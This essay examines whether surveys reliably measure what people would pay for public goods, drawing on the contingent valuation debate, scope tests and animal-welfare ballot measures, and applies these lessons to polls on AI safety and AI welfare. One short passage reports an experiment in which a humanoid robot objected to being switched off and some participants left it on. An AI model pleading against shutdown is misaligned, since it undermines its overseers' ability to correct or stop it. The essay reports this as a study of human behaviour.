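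In an early draft of the theory, printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Groves and Mark Machina explain what happens when payment is voluntary. If a charity asks whether people would give $40 to protect a forest, anyone who wants the forest protected should say yes, because that encourages the charity to start a collection. Once the collection starts, they can leave the giving to others. The survey overstates what the forest is worth to people and the donations understate it, so the gap between them is larger than the survey's error. Surveys about new products have a similar problem, because saying "I'd buy it" doesn't commit people to paying and makes the product more likely to be available if they ever want it.

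In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no question with more than two possible answers can be incentive compatible, however it is worded, unless one assumes that people don't hold certain preferences. On Quinnipiac's four-option question about the pace of AI, for example, someone who wanted to stop development but thought that option had no chance might choose "slow down" to keep the faster options from winning.

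If respondents think their answers change nothing, no answer benefits them more than another, so the theory doesn't predict which one they will give. They may still tell the truth out of habit. Carson and Groves conclude that experiments with purely hypothetical questions are "completely useless" for judging surveys that might influence a decision. They therefore dismiss much of the evidence in meta-analyses such as the one by Murphy and colleagues.

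Some evidence supports their view. In the meta-analysis by Penn and Hu, reminding people that their honest answers mattered cut the gap by 95%, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer Spending Surveys May Not Tell Real Story*. That figure comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give. Carson and Groves also point out that polls taken shortly before a referendum usually predict the result well, and that the few surveys designed to match a particular referendum have come close to the actual vote.

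A weakness of the theory is that it ignores any pleasure people take in the answer itself. If saying yes to a good cause is worth even one cent to the woman in the example, that far outweighs her five-hundredth of a cent. The Tucson voters were in one room, where a single vote had a realistic chance of costing everyone $10. A national survey is more like a national referendum, since both let people support a good cause at almost no personal risk. Surveys may match referendums for that reason, in which case the match wouldn't show that either one measures what people would pay from their own pockets.

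### From an oil spill to government policy

These arguments became important to governments because the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989 and spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Most Americans would never go there, but the damage upset many of them. Economists call the value people place on somewhere they will never visit "passive use value", and it barely affects what people buy.

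Carson's *Contingent Valuation* (2012) reports that the state of Alaska then paid for a contingent valuation study, which Carson co-wrote. The study estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Economists had put the direct losses from cancelled recreation at about $4 million, so almost the entire estimate rested on survey answers that nobody could check against behaviour.

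Exxon saw the survey results and settled for around $3 billion. About $2 billion of that was for response and restoration and only $1 billion was for damage to natural resources, so the settlement matches the survey estimate less closely than the total suggests. Because there was no trial, no court had to decide whether the method was sound.

The survey was much more detailed than a typical opinion poll. The questionnaire was 39 pages long, with another 14 pages of maps and photographs, and it described a specific plan for preventing another spill. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of that plan, which included tugs to escort tankers.

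Research that Exxon sponsored and presented at a conference concluded overall that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US Department of Commerce then set up a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, known as the NOAA panel after the department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In 1993 the panel concluded that good studies could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

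The panel recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a proposal with a stated cost. It also wanted in-person interviews, reminders that paying would leave people less money for other things, and an option not to vote. It said researchers should ask what people would pay to prevent damage, not what compensation they would demand for it. Compensation is the correct measure in theory, but the amount people would pay is lower and so more cautious. The panel also asked for evidence that answers depend on the amount of damage, which a later section covers. Analysts at NOAA have halved stated values to correct them. The simplest model of Murphy and colleagues gives a similar ratio of stated to real payments, 1.84 for a typical stated value.

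Contingent valuation has since been used in other damage claims. In 1994, Carson and several colleagues used it to value the harm from DDT and PCBs, two long-lasting pollutants, off the coast of southern California. But Carson notes that it is mostly used to weigh the costs and benefits of policies. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on it to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act, and other researchers have asked Pennsylvanians what they would pay for different ways of dealing with young offenders.

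### Hausman against Carson

Nineteen years after the NOAA report, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published two opposite verdicts on the method. Carson defended it, and Hausman (2012) rejected it in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*. The two had also been on opposite sides of the Exxon Valdez case, since Hausman had edited the volume of research that Exxon sponsored.

Hausman thought decades of work had failed to solve three problems: stated values are higher than real ones, people demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and stated values respond too little to the amount of the good. He believed that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly", and he wanted the results to have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solved these problems. He preferred to rely on elected politicians and on experts, who could,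 for example, estimate the cost of restoring a damaged habitat. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls his defence of experts controversial. The cost of restoring a habitat doesn't show whether restoring it is worthwhile.

Carson answered that governments can't avoid putting a value on things like wilderness. They value it at nothing if they leave it out of the calculation, and treat it as priceless if they ban all development. He agreed that many contingent valuation surveys are inadequate and that quick, cheap ones are likely to mislead. The surveys he defended describe a believable policy, make clear that everyone would have to pay for it, and tell people that the government will use their answers.

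Carson has the better case on Hausman's second problem, the gap between what people would pay for a public good and what they would accept as compensation for losing it. Theory predicts a large gap, and researchers have found gaps of about the same size when real money changes hands. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* makes the same argument about other oddities that critics blame on surveys. These oddities may be a problem for economists who assume that people are consistent, but they aren't a reason to trust surveys less than markets.

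Hausman is right that people usually overstate what they would pay when nothing is at stake. But the median ratio of 1.35 suggests that the typical overstatement is too small to make the answers worthless. We still don't know whether a well-designed survey can measure passive use value correctly, because there is no real payment to compare the answers with. Carson cites a large comparison in which contingent valuation gave slightly lower values than estimates based on behaviour. But that comparison covered goods whose value shows up in behaviour, for example in how far people travel to visit a lake.

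Other economists mostly took positions between Hausman's and Carson's, though closer to Carson's. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, concluded that a carefully constructed number is now probably more useful than no number. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) argued in reply to Hausman that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but accepted that the debate wasn't over.

Hausman and Carson would probably agree that most AI polls don't reliably show what the public would pay for AI safety or AI welfare. None of the polls quoted in earlier sections comes close to the standard Carson defends, so even a policymaker who sides with him has no good estimate.

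### AI questions under the same conditions

Most AI surveys don't say what a policy would cost. AIMS asked about a ban on sentient AI without telling respondents what they might lose, and Dreksler and colleagues asked about protecting AI welfare without saying who would pay for it. When something is free, everyone who values it at all has reason to say yes. The answers can show how many people place some value on AI welfare, but not whether they value it at one dollar or a thousand. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention a slowdown, but not how large it would be or whether respondents would lose anything from it.

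Few respondents have much reason to think their answers will affect anything. Carson, Groves and Machina list some signs of an inconsequential question, such as giving few details about the good or how anyone would provide it. The statement that society should protect the welfare of AI systems fits this description because it doesn't mention a law, an agency or a date. The AI Policy Institute's question about mandatory standards is more consequential, because it describes rules that Congress could pass.

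Some people believe that politicians follow the polls, but this may make their answers less accurate. Suppose a man wants light regulation of AI and expects politicians to settle halfway between what the public wants and what the companies want. If a survey asks him on a five-point scale whether AI should be regulated, his best answer is "strongly agree", because exaggerating moves the expected compromise closer to what he wants. Telling people that their answers matter encourages honesty only if the question also has two options and a cost that everyone would have to pay.

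AI surveys also cover unfamiliar things. The Tucson results suggest that this needn't be a serious problem, since hardly anyone had seen the ticket stub before, yet support for buying it was much the same in every group that might have to pay. But the experimenter could show people the stub, whereas no one can show them a sentient machine or a lower chance of human extinction. When people find a scenario hard to believe, they tend to replace it with a more plausible one. A respondent told that an inspectorate would remove all risk of an AI catastrophe may assume it would remove about half, and answer on that basis. Familiarity may matter for ordinary purchases too, as Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger gaps for specialty goods than for everyday ones.

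People may also say yes because it makes them feel generous. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that much of what people say they would pay for public goods reflects the moral satisfaction of giving. In *Explaining the Discrepancy between Intentions and Actions* (2004), 160 college students voted in hypothetical and real referendums on giving $8 to a scholarship fund. Support was higher in the hypothetical vote, and the researchers could not attribute the difference to lukewarm feelings about the fund. The wish to feel generous seems especially likely to affect answers to questions about protecting AI systems "for their own sake." It may partly explain why 22% of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted to protect even AI systems without experiences.

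### Why there is no ready-made correction

The ratios of stated to real payments can't be used to correct the AI survey figures, because they compare amounts of money, not shares of people. Dividing the 86% who supported safety standards by the median ratio of 1.35 would give 64%, and dividing by the mean of 2.6 would give 33%, so the choice of average would decide whether there was a majority.

When people overstate what a policy is worth to them, the effect on measured support depends on the price. Suppose the real value of a policy to different people is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and everyone states exactly twice the real value. At a price of $10, 95% say they would pay and 90% really would, so the survey is nearly right. At $80, 60% say they would pay but only 20% really would, so the survey overstates support by a factor of three. Without a price, nobody can work out how much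 this doubling would inflate support.

The experiments also dealt with much smaller decisions than whether to pause AI development. Half of the stated values that Murphy and colleagues collected were about $7 or less, and the highest was $301. A pause could leave a household worse off by far more than that, through lost income or delayed medical treatments, or by very little. Researchers can't explain why some gaps between stated and real payments are enormous even for small purchases, so they have no basis for predicting the gap for AI.

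In some of the cases Murphy and colleagues included, people said they would pay less than they really did, and the lowest ratio of stated to real payments was 0.76. If researchers did estimate what people would pay for AI policies, the estimates might be too high for AI welfare and too low for AI risk, or the reverse.

People would probably overstate what they would pay for AI welfare. Their only benefit from the policy would be the satisfaction of having helped, and they can get much of that by saying yes in a survey. But AIMS respondents have become less sympathetic to sentient AI since 2021, and some people who privately feel sorry for a chatbot may be too embarrassed to say so. If saying no becomes more satisfying than saying yes, surveys could understate what people would pay.

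There are more reasons to expect answers about AI risk to be too low. The policy would protect the respondents themselves, so they are less likely to say yes mostly for moral satisfaction. Some people who care a great deal about safety would still reject a household tax because they think AI companies should pay, or because they don't believe the policy would work. Their answers would look the same as those of people who place no value on safety. A frightening news story could raise the answers, at least for a while.

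If the errors go in opposite directions, comparing the two issues would be riskier than looking at either alone. Suppose the average household would really pay $20 a year for AI welfare and $60 for protection from AI catastrophe. If people overstated the first by half and understated the second by a third, their average answers would be $30 and $40. A government that divided its budget in proportion to those answers would give AI welfare 43% of the money instead of 25%.

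## Do stated views predict what people do and how they vote?

The experiments on hypothetical payments mostly involve small purchases, whereas surveys about sentient AI ask people what is right. Moral answers could be less accurate than answers about purchases, because people like to think well of themselves. But they could be more accurate at predicting votes, because voting requires about as little sacrifice as answering a survey. Researchers have compared people's moral answers with what they did in laboratories and how they voted in Swiss citizenship referendums. A series of ballot measures on farm animals provides a rougher comparison.

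### Paying to spare a stranger

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and introduced them to a stranger who was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. Participants kept what was left at the end, multiplied by a random number up to ten, so sparing the stranger completely could mean giving up £200. The stranger was working for the researchers, and the video that participants watched after each choice had been recorded in advance.

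Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while the people making real choices kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any money, but everyone in the real experiment kept some. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 others to predict the result, 74% wrongly thought people would be kinder when the choice was real.

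Part of the gap probably comes from the form of the question. The readers had to say whether they would spend the £20 or keep it, and the published average and spread match two people keeping all of it and 24 keeping none. The people making real choices had 20 separate decisions, so they could spend, say, half the money to reduce the pain, an answer the readers could not give. The real group had also signed up for a study of "economic decisions", which may have made them keener to make money.

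Participants who realised the shocks were fake would have had no reason to pay. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 who doubted least still kept £11.75 on average. Anyone who kept the money because the shocks seemed fake also had a good reason to say so afterwards, since that explanation made them look better.

In a follow-up, three more groups made imaginary choices, each with more detail than the last. One read a longer description, one worked through all 20 decisions on a computer, and one also met the stranger and felt a sample shock. The amount of money people kept rose at every step, and in the most detailed version it was almost the same as in the real experiment. That comparison involved only 35 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of £3. But most of the gap between imaginary and real choices closed without any real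 money, which suggests that the people who read a short description had misjudged themselves more than they had lied. Most AI surveys give respondents even less detail than that description did.

Real choices aren't always more selfish than hypothetical ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues told people that a painful shock would hit a cage of five mice unless they pressed a button to divert it to a cage with one mouse. (No mouse received a shock.) People who faced the cages pressed the button more often than people who only imagined them said they would. Their answers to trolley problems, the standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, poorly predicted who would press it.

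That last result is hard to interpret, because someone could reasonably treat pain in mice differently from death in humans. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this field, also objects to classifying everyone who acts as utilitarian (judging by total consequences) and everyone who does nothing as following moral rules. Someone who didn't press the button may have frozen rather than followed a rule.

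*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a similar difficulty with an experiment by Gold and colleagues. Participants decided whether one child or five children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose meals. More of them intervened to help the five than said they would in a trolley problem, but losing a meal is far less serious than being killed. Participants had no chance to make money in either this experiment or the one with mice, so these experiments can't show how people behave when doing the right thing means giving up money.

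### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin and a few other traits. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) could therefore work out how much each trait had mattered in real votes and check whether survey responses showed the same pattern.

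The researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, sampled at random and recruited by telephone. Each respondent judged invented applicants whose traits varied at random. The researchers tried five designs. Two described applicants in short paragraphs, either one or two at a time. The other three, called conjoint designs, listed the traits in a table. One table showed a single applicant, one showed two and let respondents accept or reject each, and one showed two and made respondents choose between them.

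In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced the chance of rejection by only about 3 points, and sex, age and years in Switzerland made almost no difference.

The table showing two applicants side by side came closest to these results, with estimates of how much each trait mattered that were, on average, within 2 points of the real effects. This is probably because a table makes it easy to compare two people trait by trait, which may encourage respondents to pay attention. The paragraph about a single applicant was less accurate, even though it looked much more like the leaflet that voters had received.

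The Swiss surveys were hard to match to the votes because they took place more than ten years after the last vote, and because respondents might have hidden a prejudice that a secret ballot had let voters express. But some conditions made a match easier. Swiss voters knew immigrants personally and had heard years of argument about them, and accepting an applicant cost voters no money. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that psychological theory predicts a closer match between intentions and behaviour when people risk little. That may be why the Swiss surveys did so much better than the short description of the shocks.

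Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether surveys can identify what sways voters, not whether they can predict how many will vote yes. A similar table of two imaginary AI systems might show whether people care more about a machine's capacity to suffer or its intelligence, but it could not show whether a majority would vote to protect either machine.

### Playing for money against a machine

Economic games show how people treat machines when their own pay depends on it. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran a trust game in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. Some participants played with a person and others with an AI agent, which the researchers told them was being developed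 to reason like a human. Points were worth real money, so choosing the equal split cost the second player about 60 cents.

Other participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Both earn more if they cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn even more by exploiting a partner who cooperates.

Karpus and colleagues compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from their experiment published in 2021. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, even though they expected AI to cooperate about as much as people would. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not AI. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either.

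This result was hard to predict from attitude surveys. More people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can have emotions, but a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan see robots less favourably than Westerners do. After weighing this evidence, Karpus and colleagues registered the incorrect prediction that Japanese players would exploit AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did.

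The Americans' behaviour is consistent with the 2021 AIMS survey, in which 75% of respondents with an opinion said that sentient AIs deserve respect. Nobody had told the players that the AI could suffer or had any use for the points. Someone who would never exploit a sentient AI could take this AI's points without guilt if they thought it felt nothing.

A robot's pleas can also make people reluctant to act against it. In an experiment published in 2018 by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, people worked with a small humanoid robot and were then free to switch it off. They hesitated for longer when the robot objected, and some left it on. Leaving it on required no sacrifice, so their reluctance may have been very slight, and some may have been surprised or unsure what the researchers wanted.

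Neither the games nor the switch-off experiment shows what people would give up for a machine they believed could suffer. A more direct test would replace the stranger in the shock experiment with an AI, tell participants how likely experts think it is to be sentient, and let them pay real money to spare it.

### Half the country against slaughterhouses?

Farm animals are a closer parallel to sentient AI. People disagree about how much animals matter, protecting them can be expensive, and voters have had to decide how much protection to require. The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey, has also polled Americans about animal farming in much the same way.

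In 2017 the institute asked 1,094 US adults whether they agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Of those with an opinion, 47% agreed (43% of the whole sample). In later surveys, 45% and 49% of those with an opinion agreed. Ladak and Anthis (2021), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, described the 2020 results as "strong support for a range of quite radical policy changes". But only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. In the 2017 survey, 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice, so almost everyone who supported the ban must have agreed with that too.

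Norwood and Murray (2018), who thought the results "seemed outrageous", asked the question again and also found 47% support. They then asked supporters whether they had known that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. About 27% said they had not, and excluding them reduced support to 34%. Even that may be too high, since people may be embarrassed to admit they misunderstood a question.

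In a 2022 survey, Rethink Priorities described the ban as a proposal by some members of Congress and gave an argument on each side. Supporters said it was wrong to kill animals, while opponents said people had a right to eat meat and existing practices were humane. Of 2,698 respondents, 16% supported the ban and 68% opposed it. The survey also included many other questions about animals, which could have made people more sympathetic.

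These respondents also had to explain their answers. In a smaller experiment, Rethink Priorities gave 700 people the same arguments but asked only half of them to explain their answers. After weighting, support was 8% among those who had to explain and 20% among the rest. Before weighting, the figures were 11.5% and 16.5%, a difference just small enough to be due to chance. Presenting both sides' arguments probably lowered support more than asking for reasons did. Mentioning Congress and recruiting through Prolific may also have made support lower than in 2017.

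### The vote in Denver

In November 2024, Denver voted on whether to close its only slaughterhouse, a lamb plant with 160 workers, and ban new ones. About 65% voted against (Colorado Sun, 2024). The 35% in favour falls between the 47% in the Sentience Institute's poll and the 19% in Rethink Priorities' larger survey when undecided respondents are excluded.

The Denver vote suggests that the 19% poll result is closer to the truth than the 47% or a figure halfway between them, though it doesn't confirm this. Both polls asked about a national ban, which would have taken most meat off the shelves. Denver's measure would have closed a single plant in a progressive city, and residents could still have bought lamb. If only 35% of them would accept that, 47% of all Americans probably wouldn't vote for a national ban.

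A campaign also gives people reasons they didn't have when a pollster called. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Lessons from a New Wave of Pro-Animal Ballot Initiatives* (2025), Aidan Kankyoku, a leader of the group behind the measure, recounts that opponents talked about jobs, with advertisements showing employees who had risen from janitor to manager. They could also cite a Colorado State University analysis that estimated a worst-case loss of more than 2,700 jobs across the industry, a figure Kankyoku considers wildly inflated. The central committee of Denver's Democratic Party opposed the measure by 207 votes to 12.

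Kankyoku puts the opponents' spending at over $2 million and his own side's at about $300,000, though Food Safety News' *No changes involving animals came about in Colorado elections* (2024) gives only $729,000 for the opponents. A lobbyist told him that the party's endorsement could move the result by at least 20 points. Losing campaigners and lobbyists have reasons to believe that money and contacts decide elections, so 20 points may be an overestimate. Even half that effect would make a forecast based on an early poll unreliable.

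According to Kankyoku, the only precinct that voted for the ban was Globeville, the working-class neighbourhood where the plant stands, while the wealthiest areas opposed it most strongly. So the jobs argument didn't work best near the plant, though living there may have given residents other reasons to want the plant gone.

### What voters accept and reject

Several other votes help show why support at the ballot box varies. Axios' *Live election results* (2024) gives the vote count for a proposed ban on new fur products, which was on the same Denver ballot. RFD-TV's *Voting for American Ag* quotes a pork industry leader on a factory-farm ban in Sonoma County, California, that would have closed 21 farms. *DC and Denver Voters Ban Foie Gras* (Roth, 2026) reports two votes on foie gras, which is made by force-feeding ducks and geese. The California and Swiss results come from Kankyoku's account,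 and the Sioux Falls result comes from Rethink Priorities.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Ban extreme confinement of farm animals and sales of the resulting products | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Ban factory farming nationwide | 37% |
| Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 2022 | Ban new slaughterhouses within the city | 48% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses | 35% |
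| Denver, 2024 | Ban making and selling new fur products | 42% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Ban factory farms | 15% |
| Denver, 2026 | Ban foie gras made by force-feeding | 67% |
| Washington, DC, 2026 | Ban foie gras made by force-feeding | 73% |

The change in Denver is the most informative because the same group organised all three of the city's measures. Focal News' *Denver Voters Back Foie Gras Ban by 36 Points* (2026) reports that fewer than 20 local restaurants served foie gras, and Westword's *Duck! Push to Get Foie Gras Ban on Denver Ballot* notes that nobody in the city made it. Opponents had no local producer to defend and few diners who would miss the dish. They argued that the ban took away choice and would lead to more bans, and they lost by 36 points.

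Voters seem to care less about how drastic a proposal sounds than about what they would lose. The foie gras measures banned the sale of a product outright, while California's measure let farmers keep selling eggs and pork if they gave the animals more room. All of these passed easily. The proposals that would have shut down existing farms or slaughterhouses all failed, and Sonoma County, which would have lost 21 local farms, rejected its measure by the widest margin.

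The fur ban fits this pattern less well. Few people in Denver depend on buying new fur, and Kankyoku's group had expected the measure to pass fairly easily. The Democratic committee opposed it almost as heavily as the slaughterhouse ban, which suggests that endorsements can defeat a proposal even when it would affect most voters very little. Sharing a ballot with the slaughterhouse measure may also have made the fur ban look like part of a larger attack on the meat industry.

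A Sioux Falls ballot measure against slaughterhouses in the city narrowly failed, with 48% of the vote. Its backers said they didn't mind slaughterhouses outside the city, so the result can't be read as support for animal welfare. Similarly, poll support for banning sentient AI can't be read as concern for the AI's welfare, because people may favor a ban for other reasons.

These votes aren't a fair sample of radical ideas, because most such ideas never reach voters. In 2026, a proposal to outlaw hunting, fishing and many ordinary farming practices in Oregon didn't get enough valid signatures (VanderHart 2026, *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot*). Campaigners also screen their own ideas. A former strategist at the Humane Society of the United States told Kankyoku's group that they would never start an initiative with less than 60% support in early polling.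 Campaigners evidently expect to lose some of that support before election day.

Polls become more accurate once people have heard the campaign. In a pretest for a study of Swiss referendums, *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior* reports a correlation of 0.81 between how people intended to vote and how they voted, where 1 is a perfect match. By the time of a referendum, voters know what the proposal is and who opposes it, whereas people polled on an idea that no legislature has debated can only give a first reaction.

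### Voting for one thing and buying another

Many people vote to ban products they continue to buy. Economists call this the vote–buy gap, and Andrew Paul and colleagues studied it in a 2019 experiment on cage-free eggs. A consistent person could behave this way, even though it looks like hypocrisy.

Suppose eggs from uncaged hens cost 5 cents more each, and a household eats 300 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays. Buying them costs the household an extra $15 a year and improves life for about one hen. A ban on cages would cost the household the same but improve life for every hen in the state. Someone might think $15 is too much to pay for one hen but very little to pay for millions, and so vote for the ban while still buying the cheaper eggs until it passes.

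A less flattering explanation is that voters may not realise the ban would raise prices. They may also enjoy supporting a kind cause when a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result. Or the people who vote may differ from the people who buy most of the eggs. A pollster could test whether people had considered the price increase by stating it in the question. People who want everyone to share the cost would still support the ban, while those who hadn't thought about the price might change their minds.

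The same gap could appear with AI. A voter might want companies to protect systems that could be sentient, yet use the cheapest chatbot available. If nobody bought a more expensive chatbot with better safeguards for the system's welfare, that would be weak evidence against public support for a law requiring those safeguards, but much stronger evidence that voluntary schemes won't work.

### Which votes would AI proposals resemble?

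Like the slaughterhouse statement, the AIMS statement supporting a global ban on AI sentience includes no downside, opposing argument or alternative. The 69% support in 2026 could therefore fall a good deal during a campaign.

Support for a ban on sentient AI might not shrink as much as support for closing slaughterhouses did. Americans eat meat every day, but hardly any of them think they are using a sentient machine, so a ban might seem to affect them as little as the foie gras ban affected people in Denver. Opponents would have to convince voters that the ban threatened the AI they already use. AI companies could afford to campaign on that argument, and uncertainty about which systems are sentient would make it easier.

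A long pause in AI development is more like the slaughterhouse measure, since opponents could point to lost jobs and delayed medical treatments. Mandatory safety standards are more like California's confinement rules, because companies could stay in business at a higher cost. The best guide to a vote on such standards is the 59% support for national-security testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll, because those respondents had read critics' arguments. Welfare standards for sentient AI have less support. In the 2026 AIMS survey, 51% of people with an opinion supported them, well short of the strategist's 60% even before opponents had made their case.

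## Do answers reflect the size and probability of the harm?

Ballot measures let people accept or reject a whole proposal, but a regulator deciding how strict to make an AI safety rule also needs to know whether the public would give up more to prevent a larger or more probable harm. If people would pay the same to remove a 1% risk of catastrophe as to remove a 10% risk, their answers can't help to set a budget. Economists use scope tests to check for this insensitivity.

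### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The questionnaire explained that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that a new rule could require wire-net covers. It then asked how much people would pay for the covers through higher prices. The researchers randomly varied the number of birds the covers would save.

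| Birds saved per year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Individual answers varied so much that the $8 gap between the first and last rows has a margin of error of about $29. People might therefore be willing to pay up to $37 more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, but that is still far less than a hundred times as much. The figures leave out 29% of respondents, mostly people who named no amount or objected to paying.

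Exxon funded the study and stood to gain if it discredited contingent valuation. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the scope test. The result helped persuade the NOAA panel to require such tests.

Kahneman and Knetsch's idea that people pay for moral satisfaction would explain the result, since helping 2,000 birds may feel as good as helping 200,000. In 1999, Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed that people picture a single bird soaked in oil, however many birds there are, and decide how much to pay based on how much the picture upsets them.

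The questionnaire may also have given people a reason to treat the three versions alike. Carson (1997) points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the questionnaire described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the survival of the flocks rather than individual birds could reasonably see little difference between the versions.

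A few very large answers also obscured part of the pattern. After Carson trimmed the highest and lowest answers, the typical payment was about $47 for saving almost none of the bird population and about $64 for saving 2% of it. The difference is statistically significant, but respondents would pay only about a third more to save a hundred times as many birds. Carson concedes that the study is evidence of insensitivity if one trusts a quick survey in a shopping mall.

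Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The mean payments were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers, the means were $54, $62 and $88, which are at least in the right order.

More broadly, Carson replies that insensitivity comes mainly from bad surveys, and he counts more than 30 relevant tests that used separate samples. Even some Exxon-sponsored evidence supports him. In a study by Peter Diamond and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area made up about a tenth of the total by size.

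An implausibly large promise can hide sensitivity to scope, because people who doubt it may offer no more than they would for a small one. Respondents may also think that a smaller and a larger version of a proposal would achieve the same thing. If a survey proposes buying a habitat to save two endangered species, and five live there, respondents will reasonably assume that all five benefit. AI surveys could easily make this mistake, since someone asked to pay for rules against AI-designed bioweapons may assume that the same rules would keep AI under human control.

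Even a survey that passes a scope test may not be sensitive enough, because the test checks only whether people would pay more to prevent a larger harm, not how much more. Economic theory doesn't say exactly how much more people should pay to save more birds, since the 200,000th bird may matter less to someone than the first, but it does give an answer for small risks of death. A person who would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying should pay nearly $20 to remove a two-in-a-million chance, because neither amount affects what else they can afford. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about such risks in 1999 and found that stated payments usually rose by much less than that.

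### Extinction and very large numbers of minds

Sensitivity to scope is harder to test for extinction, because people disagree about what makes it bad. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst, but they saw a bigger difference between the first two futures than between the last two. More people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the researchers drew attention to the long future that would be lost. People who think only of those alive today could therefore answer very differently from people who think of all later generations, even if both groups understand the question.

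It isn't even clear that a sensible person's answer should depend on the number of digital minds. Suppose a company runs a million identical copies of an AI system that can suffer. Some people will think this is a million times as bad as running one. Others will think that extra copies having exactly the same experience add little. If a survey finds that people would pay the same to protect one copy as a million, they may hold the second view or they may not have noticed the number. The main AIMS statements don't mention how many sentient AIs there would be, so the answers can't show whether people care about the number.

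A separate problem is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so respondents may ignore a figure given in the question and use their own. In the bird survey, most people had no reason to doubt the stated number of birds that the covers would save.

### Asking for a number

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. It also estimated that 13% of people would answer zero. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution instead of a single average.

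Rounding explains some of these answers. It matters little in the middle of the scale, where someone who believes 13% might write 15%, but far more near zero. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, a person who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 must answer 0% or 1%, and 1% overstates their belief a hundredfold.

People who answer 50% may not mean it as a probability. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people often use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Suppose 80% of a sample believe the chance is 5% and the other 20% write 50% because they don't know. The mean is then 14%, nearly three times the estimate of everyone who has a view, while the median is still 5%. One remedy is to ask people what they meant by 50%. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, have asked some people who answered 50% whether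 they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure.

Verbal scales avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell what probability people have in mind. When Elsey and Moss offered verbal options in April 2023, the most common answer was that extinction in the next 50 years was "not at all likely". Two months later, only 13% of people gave a zero chance of extinction by 2100. The longer period may account for part of the difference, but many people probably use "not at all likely" for a chance of around 1%, which is too high to treat as zero when the outcome is extinction.

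Other scales combine probability and severity in one answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents rate whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, from 1 ("Always an opportunity") to 7 ("Always a risk"). A person who expects frequent minor scams and a person who fears a small chance of extinction could both choose 6.

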